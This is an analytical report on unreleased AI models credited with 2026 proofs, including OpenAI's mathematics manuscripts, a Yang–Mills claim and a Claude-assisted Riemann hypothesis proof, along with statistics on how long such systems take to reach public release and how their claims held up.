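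OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published one family of results for roughly every eleven. The company had not disclosed how many problems it tried in any of the earlier mathematical cases. The disclosure shows that the model usually failed, but one in eleven isn't quite its success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and one problem may have led to several results.

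Most results followed a fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. As with the ten Astra proofs, this figure covers only successful attempts. If the failed attempts took equally long, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each family it published, which is still little for research mathematics. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the most prominent results, on the zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, didn't follow this procedure, so the average doesn't apply to them.

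About 42% of the main results have Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

The first errors emerged within a day. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November report credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

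Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a low error rate, 2.4%, but it can't be final because hardly anybody had read the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean versions.

A correct result isn't necessarily useful. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Lean had verified one of the seven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were rubbish that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he read cited other people's work better than earlier ones did. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era and mattered more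 than the Navier–Stokes proof.

### The missing failures and prompts

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. A total of 4,000 shows how often the model failed, but not which problems it failed to solve. A list would let mathematicians check whether the failures were harder than the successes or concentrated in certain fields. They could also give the same problems to public models. This test would be especially useful for measuring the hidden frontier, because OpenAI has published no solutions to those problems that a later model could learn from.

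Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspected the model had chosen them itself. Infobae reports that Scientific American asked OpenAI about this and got no reply. If the suspicion is correct, the figure of 4,000 is less informative, since a model may propose questions it has a good chance of answering.

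OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If true, this would be more impressive evidence of the model's ability than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took thousands of agents and a lot of direction. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The claim also leaves open how many times OpenAI ran each prompt.

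OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians formed in September after the Navier–Stokes dispute. The panel had recommended that AI companies disclose the model, the prompts and the cost of their results. OpenAI gave an average cost and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It withheld the model's name, the prompts and the computation used on each problem.

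### Three more claims, one of them sealed

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more famous problems, and published the model's output for two of them.

The first is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle of fixed length pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that in *n*-dimensional space it must still have dimension *n*. People had proved it for up to three dimensions, and the release of 6 October contained a claimed proof for four. OpenAI now claimed a proof for any number of dimensions.

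The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A computer can solve a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables by trying all 2^*n* combinations. For a standard type of puzzle called 3-SAT, the hypothesis says that even the best method needs about 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Researchers in many fields had relied on it to argue that certain tasks must be slow. If it is false, then for any δ above zero, some method can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(δ*n*) steps, though such methods could still be too slow to use in practice.

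The third result was about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, by constructing it rigorously, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who would decide what to do with it and wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

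For about two weeks outsiders had nothing to check, whereas the Sora videos had let people judge that model's output for themselves. On 10 November the committee published the proof's Lean code with an assessment that supported the result, but kept the long written proof private.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has long criticised hype in theoretical physics, read the published material and called OpenAI's claim extremely misleading. His objection concerns what the theorem means, not whether it is true. Physicists can approximate Yang–Mills theory on a grid and then make the grid finer. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but doesn't by itself show what the limit is like. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that settles to some value, but knowing this doesn't reveal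 the value.

The official description of the problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and that the company hasn't separately established comparable properties. If he has read the proof correctly, OpenAI didn't solve the existence part of the prize problem, even if the Lean code is all correct. The exclusion is clear in the official text, so the dispute is over how much the proof shows about its limit.

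Woit also pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had claimed results about quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and "completions of the Standard Model" of particle physics. The committee's release covered neither. He saw little sense in still keeping the written proof private, because within hours of the code's release other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations.

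### Whether the public can use the model

OpenAI had not released the model by the end of November 2026. In October, the company said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. On 29 November, Infobae still described the model as not yet public, which puts the interval between the Navier–Stokes announcement and any release at 82 days or more.

OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2, during this period. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Astra and the cheaper Sol became available on 17 November to paying subscribers in OpenAI's work and coding tools and to developers through the API. A version of Sol was available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations on paid plans from 23 November, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

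GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI is not known to have linked it to the Navier–Stokes model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises improvements in office work, coding, science and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. That is a good upgrade, but it doesn't resemble the "step change" that OpenAI's researchers described in September. And 12 days after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, Infobae described the Navier–Stokes model as unreleased.

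This evidence doesn't rule out a connection between the two models. OpenAI could have used the internal model to help train GPT-6.2, or built both from the same pretrained model. It may also have chosen not to advertise mathematics because it wants to sell to accountants and lawyers. If OpenAI names GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor, the release interval was 70 days. For now, it is safer to treat them as separate models.

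Public rankings are also a poor guide to what a company has internally. On release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the combined index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. That put OpenAI in second place among released models, ten weeks after its unreleased model had solved a Millennium problem.

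## A research version of Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Like Navier–Stokes, it is a Millennium problem. Alpöge's work on fluid equations, which led to the September dispute with OpenAI, had been a private project. This time he used a version of Claude that was not available to the public.

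### Primes and the zeta function

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Below a trillion, it gives about 37.6 billion and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Counting primes can confirm the error for particular numbers, but it can't rule out a much larger error for higher ones. If the hypothesis is true, the error below a large number *x* grows hardly faster than √*x*, and for a trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million.

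Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and if the zero has real part β, the wave grows roughly like *x*^β. Riemann's hypothesis is that β is always ½. When *x* is a trillion, *x*^0.5 is a million and *x*^0.75 is a billion, so even one zero in the wrong place would eventually make the formula much less accurate.

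### How the argument works

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions, so he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. But mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, which they can't do with whole numbers.

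Alpöge replaced the repeats with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying he expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

A toy calculation shows where the square root could come from. The benefit of a chain grows in proportion to its length, while the cost of controlling it grows with the square of its length. Suppose that *m* lifts limit the error *R* by

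*m* · *R* ≤ *X* + *m*², so *R* ≤ *X*/*m* + *m*.

If *X* is a million, a chain of 10 lifts gives a limit of about 100,000, and so does a chain of 100,000 lifts. The best choice is 1,000 lifts, the square root of a million, which gives a limit of 2,000. The real argument is far more complex and draws on many branches of modern number theory.

### What the checkers established

Alpöge published the proof in Lean with a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

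Andrew Sutherland, who had also commented on OpenAI's manuscripts, compiled every file without errors. He found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis itself or any other unproved result.

People still had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The risk of a mistake is small because other people wrote that statement long before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They also used their definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, and doing so would probably have exposed a serious mistake. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

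The checking software could also have a bug. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, exists in several versions written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of these versions accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that there is a formal proof that con-leche can't accept an incorrect argument.

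Compiling a Lean file can run programs, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the check. The groups therefore also ran the checkers on an export, a plain list of logical steps that can't run anything. The theorem could now be wrong only if several separate programs missed the same error or everyone missed a fault in the formal statement, and both are very unlikely.

### Making the proof readable

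The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the original files contained comments. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. When the volunteers deleted everything the theorem didn't use, the code shrank by only about 8% and no longer compiled.

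On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the compact one 76,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with direction and advice from the staff. Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method. Roughly, he expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

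The original length was therefore a poor measure of the proof's difficulty. Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking when he remarked that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure early coverage had also repeated.

A commenter quoted by ITHome claimed to have rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines using the public GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan, before Anthropic published its version. If this is true, a publicly available model could already do much of the shortening. But rewriting a known proof is much easier than finding one.

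Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also checked the compact version, is writing an account for mathematicians with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. By December no journal had published a complete human-readable account. The Fields medalist James Maynard said he was very excited, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

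The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules date from before AI.

### Two other announcements on the same day

Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a new Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it is stronger than OpenAI's September solution and would have been huge news on any other day. The result came 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, but it doesn't show that the public could match OpenAI's internal model by then, because Alpöge also had access to an unreleased model, though it is unclear whether the pair used it.

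A few hours after Alpöge's Riemann announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI. Masullo was aiming for a more general result than Alpöge's, about a larger family of functions related to zeta. He had planned to spend about another year on the draft.

Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, feared that silence would leave people thinking creative mathematics now required AI. About eight hours after publishing the draft, Vakil added that readers had used AI models to find problems in it, but he didn't take a position on whether Masullo's strategy works. The draft is also incomplete, since a note on page 522 still says to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

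Conrad considered Masullo's approach credible and criticised Alpöge for rushing to publish before he fully understood his own proof, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明*. The criticism is fair by scholarly custom, but Alpöge's proof is still more certain than Masullo's, because it has passed a complete check and Masullo's may or may not be repairable. If Masullo's can be repaired, a mathematician working without AI was perhaps a year or two from the same result.

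### What is known about the system

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used. In the Axios report on employees' fears about unreleased models, Mills calls it an unreleased "research" version. In December IBTimes Australia still described it as internal. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a profile of Alpöge. In a general statement about policy, a spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

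Anthropic has not explained how the research version relates to Claude Fable 5.2 or any other public model. It could be a stronger model, an early version of a future product, or a similar model with more computation and fewer restrictions.

In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the share of the relevant zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Alpöge was one of two staff mathematicians who examined that work. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a full proof, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they used the same model. The later success could have come from a better model, Alpöge's guidance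 or a larger budget.

The budget is also unknown, and the size of the proof gives only a minimum. If a line of Lean averages 12 tokens, writing out the original files once takes about 210 million tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charged for Fable 5's output. This excludes reasoning and failed attempts, so the actual cost could be hundreds of times higher. OpenAI disclosed much more about the computation behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

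The only account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge. He says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he based his description of them on a machine-written summary and it might make no sense. A specialist who had dreamed of solving this problem since he was a student steered the model, so the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone than a result from a single prompt would be. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that the published material contains no procedure that a subscriber could follow with the public Claude.

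Alpöge may also have had help from work published by OpenAI, a competitor. His timeline runs from 6 October, the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, to 16 November. thezvi attributes the first entry, a "Stepanov determinant", to OpenAI, while Head Topics treats 6 October as the start of Alpöge's own research.

Alpöge held the result back for only a few days. He contacted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, late on 15 November to ask whether he could announce it, and published it the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied a commercial motive. The company seems to have had the proof for less than a week before publication, but nobody outside the company knows how long it had had the model.

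### What forecasters expected

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%, according to Understanding AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement. Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05%.

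These forecasts differ in how badly they failed. The superforecasters gave the proof a 10% chance, so a single miss is only weak evidence against them. Someone who had thought them exactly as credible as an optimist who gave 50% should now favour the optimist by five to one, which is a real change of mind but far from certainty. The Metaculus date may also have lagged behind what its users believed, because many of them don't update their forecasts regularly.

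The prediction market price of a bet that somebody will settle P versus NP before 2028 then rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. thezvi called the jump an overreaction, but thought 5% had been too low.

### General ability or checkable problems

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, considered the proof an alarming sign. People had said in advance that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a warning of dangerously capable AI. This made it different from earlier results, where a sceptic could say that AI companies were picking off whichever famous problems happened to suit their models. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including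 building better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further.

Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but also describes another, in which AI models could prove the hardest theorems but still struggle with most tasks outside mathematics and programming, such as planning a wedding.

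The two views are closer than they look, because Yudkowsky's argument is also about work that people can test. They differ mainly over how much important work people can test. In AI research, a developer can quickly measure whether a change makes training faster. It is much harder to check whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years or whether a model will behave safely in new situations.

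The Riemann proof can't settle this, since Lean could check every step of it. Alpöge's account does include some work that no software could check at the time. He chose the setting and the ideas to combine, which suggests that human judgment still mattered most where feedback was scarce. But Claude proposed using √*X* lifts, which was also a judgment about where an unfinished argument should go.

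## How far ahead each system was: the cases compared

The eight cases involve ten systems, because two companies reported gold-medal scores in 2025 and OpenAI announced the unit-distance proof separately from the ten Astra results. In the table, a plus sign marks an interval that hasn't ended. These intervals are counted to 4 December 2026 unless the cell gives another date, on the assumption that the two newest systems were still unreleased then.

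| System | Announced | What the developer showed | Who checked it | General release | Release interval | Matching interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | Videos of up to a minute | Nobody independent | 9 Dec 2024, as Sora Turbo | 298 days | About 4 to 6 months, judged by eye |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 25 Jul 2024 | 28 of 42 olympiad points | Two mathematicians, and Lean for AlphaProof | None known | 21+ months (to May 2026); 475 days to the published method | Unknown |
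| o3-preview | 20 Dec 2024 | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, over 25% on FrontierMath | ARC Prize for ARC, only OpenAI for FrontierMath | 16 Apr 2025, a different model | 117 days | At most 356 days for ARC, unknown for FrontierMath |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 Jul 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Three graders hired by OpenAI | Unknown | About 4+ months (to Nov 2025) | At most 74 days, with a scaffold |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 21 Jul 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Olympiad coordinators | 1 Aug 2025, a weaker version | 11 days | At most 72 days, with a scaffold |
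| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | AISI and METR | 9 Jun 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 days | At most 23 days for AISI's first result, unknown for the partners' version |
| Unit-distance model | 20 May 2026 | Disproof of the conjecture | Nine mathematicians, later Lean | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 Aug 2026 | Ten mathematical results | Lean | 4 Sep 2026 | 33 days to the first customers, 34 to general release | Unknown |
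| Navier–Stokes model | 8 Sep 2026 | Proof of a blow-up | Lean | None by 29 Nov | 87+ days | Unknown |
| Research version of Claude | 20 Nov 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative | None known | 14+ days | Unknown |

Astra has two figures because its first release was restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business customers and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to get it a day later, so anyone willing to pay that much could then use it.

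Customers had waited at least 82 days for the Navier–Stokes model when a source last described it as unreleased. The interval for the unit-distance model is unknown, because OpenAI may have been selling it for months under a name it never connected with the proof.

### Intervals that have not ended

The five finished release intervals are 11, 34, 63, 117 and 298 days. Their average is about 105 days and their median is 63, but both figures are probably too low because they exclude systems that are still unreleased. Systems with long waits are the most likely to be excluded, as AlphaProof is after more than 21 months, and the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for their final intervals.

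Including unfinished waits at their current length doesn't fully solve the problem, because the research version of Claude would count as a 14-day wait when the actual wait could turn out to be a year.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, handles this better. Each system stays in the calculation for as long as outsiders know it was unreleased. Leaving out the unit-distance model, there are nine systems. Google released one of them on day 11, so 8/9 remained. The research version of Claude drops out at day 14, since nobody yet knows what happens after that. Of the seven systems still in the calculation, one came out on day 34, and one of the remaining six came out on day 63. The estimated share still unreleased after 63 days is therefore

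8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.63.

The share falls below half on day 117, when OpenAI released o3, so the estimated median wait is 117 days, nearly twice the median of the finished intervals alone. The estimate is rough because only three or four systems were left in the calculation by then.

Even this estimate is generous to the developers, because it counts less capable products as successors. In four of the five finished cases, the product was worse at what the developer had shown. Sora Turbo's clips were a third as long, and o3 scored 53% on puzzles where the preview had scored at least 75.7%. The public Deep Think reached bronze level instead of gold, and Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Astra may be the exception, if customers got a version as good as the one that found the proofs.

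### Why the two intervals diverge

If a product can do everything the announced system did, its release ends the matching interval too, unless a rival has already ended it. So the matching interval can be longer than the release interval only when the product is weaker than the announced system.

A model called o3 went on sale 117 days after OpenAI announced the o3 preview, but it took about a year for a generally released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, to equal the preview's best ARC score, on 11 December 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Altman had declared a "code red" a few weeks earlier, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result. By then, Google had also reached the o3 preview's score with a preview of its own. So although customers waited about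 a year, OpenAI's lead over Google's internal systems may have been much shorter.

Rivals released video generators before OpenAI released Sora. KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here with a Turbo version to boot* cites estimates that Kling's website had 9.4 million visits and Runway's had 7.1 million in November 2024, the month before Sora's release. Visits measure demand rather than quality, but many users also remarked that Sora Turbo's videos were very similar to those of Chinese generators. This suggests that these rivals were close to the released product, though not necessarily to the February model. Altman attributed the slow progress to safety work and the need for more computing capacity. A company with a weaker model could therefore overtake OpenAI in the market if it had less safety work to do or needed less computing capacity.

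Mythos Preview's interval could fall on either side, depending on the test. GPT-5.5 matched AISI's first result 40 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, but AISI had no public match for the partners' version in May. In September OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. That doesn't settle when the public caught up, because a developer's score doesn't show how much of this work the released model will do for an ordinary customer.

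For the proofs of 2026, publication spoiled the test, since later models may have trained on them.

### What put each system ahead

An announced system can beat public ones because its model is stronger, it gets more test-time compute, it uses a specialised scaffold, or someone selects its best outputs. A tester can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the others fixed, which few of the cases allow.

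| System | Likely sources of the lead | Can outsiders separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Stronger model, selected clips | No |
| AlphaProof | Specialised model and scaffold, test-time compute | Mostly |
| o3-preview | Stronger model, many attempts, training on ARC puzzles | Partly |
| The two olympiad models | Stronger models, test-time compute, possibly scaffolds | No, though tests on public models help |
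| Mythos Preview | Stronger model | Mostly, on AISI's tests |
| Unit-distance model | Stronger model, choice of problem | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger model, choice of problems | Partly |
| Navier–Stokes model | Stronger model, large scaffold, test-time compute, direction by staff | No |
| Research version of Claude | Expert guidance, possibly a stronger model or more test-time compute | No |

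On ARC, the o3 preview's best score was 34.5 points above the released model's 53%. The same preview model gained 11.8 of those points when its attempts increased from six to 1,024. Some of the remaining 22.7 points must come from the preview having six attempts where the released model had one. Those extra attempts would account for roughly 4 points at the preview's own rate of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, or roughly 12 at the rate of 15 points that Vahdati and colleagues found across many ARC systems.

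Extra attempts account for between 16 and 24 points, or roughly half to two thirds of the gap. The other 11 to 19 points come from some mixture of a stronger model, longer reasoning and practice on ARC puzzles, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

More attempts also help less when the score is already high. On the 400 public puzzles, increasing the attempts to 1,024 raised the preview's score only from 82.8% to 91.5%.

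Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much compute a system used. ARC Prize reports that the larger run on the unpublished puzzles took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, against 1.3 minutes for the smaller one. The larger run used about 172 times the compute but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because OpenAI ran many attempts at once. The olympiad's 4.5-hour sessions and the 88 hours spent on Navier–Stokes are also weak evidence of how much work those systems did.

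DeepMind's paper makes AlphaProof the best-documented case. Test-time compute added 25 points to its score on past olympiad problems, but AlphaProof beat the best listed rival even when its search used the least compute. Specialised training had therefore given DeepMind a lead before it used any extra compute on hard problems.

Outside evaluators provide the clearest evidence that a stronger model mattered. Under AISI's common token limit, Mythos Preview completed an attack that Opus 4.6 never finished. On Epoch AI's unsolved conjectures, with the same nominal budget, Astra solved two and the public models solved none. That lead is real but much smaller than ten solved problems would suggest to someone unaware that OpenAI chose which results to publish.

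The olympiad scores leave it unclear how far ahead the unreleased systems were, because outsiders closed most of the gap by putting a public model in a better scaffold. OpenAI and Google could resolve this by publishing scores from a single attempt with no scaffold.

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI combined a new model, about 10,000 agents and ideas pooled by its staff. OpenAI says the agents sent 2.7 million messages. That is about one message for every 48,000 output tokens, so the agents probably spent most of their output on their own work. The messages may still have been important, because a single good idea can save thousands of agents from working in the wrong direction. A run of the same model without messages would show how much they contributed, but OpenAI hasn't reported one.

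Discarding bad clips makes a video model's output look better than it typically is. In mathematics, discarding failed proofs can't make a false theorem pass Lean, but it does hide how often the model fails. OpenAI's later figure of 4,000 attempted problems was therefore more informative than any single solution published with it.

### How the claims held up

The headline mathematical results have held up best. Nobody has overturned the olympiad solutions, the unit-distance disproof, the Astra results, the Navier–Stokes theorem (as checked in Lean) or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

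The Riemann proof was also checked much faster than expected. On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times wrote that reviewers would probably need weeks, but the joint certification came the next day. It covered the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, which IBTimes Australia doesn't mention in its account of the certification.

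o3-preview's ARC scores survived as measurements but misled people about the coming product, and its FrontierMath score still depends on OpenAI's word. Google's olympiad claim caused less confusion because the company published its product's lower score.

Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks on simulated networks, but its lead over earlier models in finding software flaws is less certain. Sora's videos were probably genuine, but they came without a success rate that viewers could test later.

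OpenAI's Yang–Mills result, which is outside the eight cases, is more disputed than the headline proofs. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee of physicists confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the existence part of the prize problem. Peter Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* because he thinks the official problem description excludes this kind of proof. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone", but the comments that Mint quotes don't address Woit's objection.

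There was no such dispute over the Riemann proof because Mathlib already contained an accepted statement of the hypothesis. For Yang–Mills, people still have to agree on what counts as a solution, and they can't use Lean to settle that.

### Whether the intervals are getting shorter

In order of announcement, the finished release intervals are 298, 117, 11, 63 and 34 days. The apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orderings of these numbers, 14 (about 12%) show a decline at least as consistent as this one. Consistency here is the number of pairs in which the later interval is shorter.

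The cutoff date also biases the recent cases towards short intervals. Mythos Preview, the earliest 2026 system in the table, was announced 241 days before 4 December, so none of the table's 2026 systems could yet have a finished interval as long as Sora's 298 days, even if developers had become slower.

The matching intervals, with limits of 356, 74 and 23 days, also seem to show the public catching up faster, but they have similar problems. The 74-day match needed someone able to run a special scaffold, and the 23-day match was with an early version of Mythos Preview. The last four systems have no known matching interval. The tasks also changed, from videos and puzzles to cyberattacks and research mathematics, where developers have different reasons to hold a system back and the public has different ways to catch up.

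Finally, these are prominent cases chosen because a developer announced something before releasing it. Developers announce and release many other systems at the same time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) shows that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and its scores together on 17 November 2026, a release interval of zero. If developers made more such launches, the typical wait would fall without changing any number in the table. Systems that developers never mention would make the true figure higher.

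Establishing a trend would require recording every major result from the same developers and running the same test on each new public model. ARC-AGI-1 came closest to allowing this, but the best public models now score about 98% on it, which leaves almost no room to measure how far ahead the next unreleased system is.

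## What the disclosures say about the size of the hidden frontier

Outsiders learned from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that the company had a system that could produce such a proof with about 10,000 agents in four days. They didn't learn what else the system could do, or whether OpenAI had a stronger one. An announced result sets only a minimum for the hidden frontier, because the developer chooses what to show and when.

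Evidence for an upper limit on what an unreleased system can do has to come from failures, which companies rarely publish. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis with the budget it had. A failure like this is weaker evidence than a correct proof, because the same system might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computation or an expert's help. Three months later Levent Alpöge had a proof, using a version of Claude that may have been the same model.

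Companies sometimes say what their systems can't do. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI can't yet build its own successor without human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He was warning that it might soon be able to, so he had little reason to understate what already existed. Mills reported that internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. These limits are probably right, but they are so high that unreleased systems could be either slightly or very far ahead of released ones.

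### Distortions in both directions

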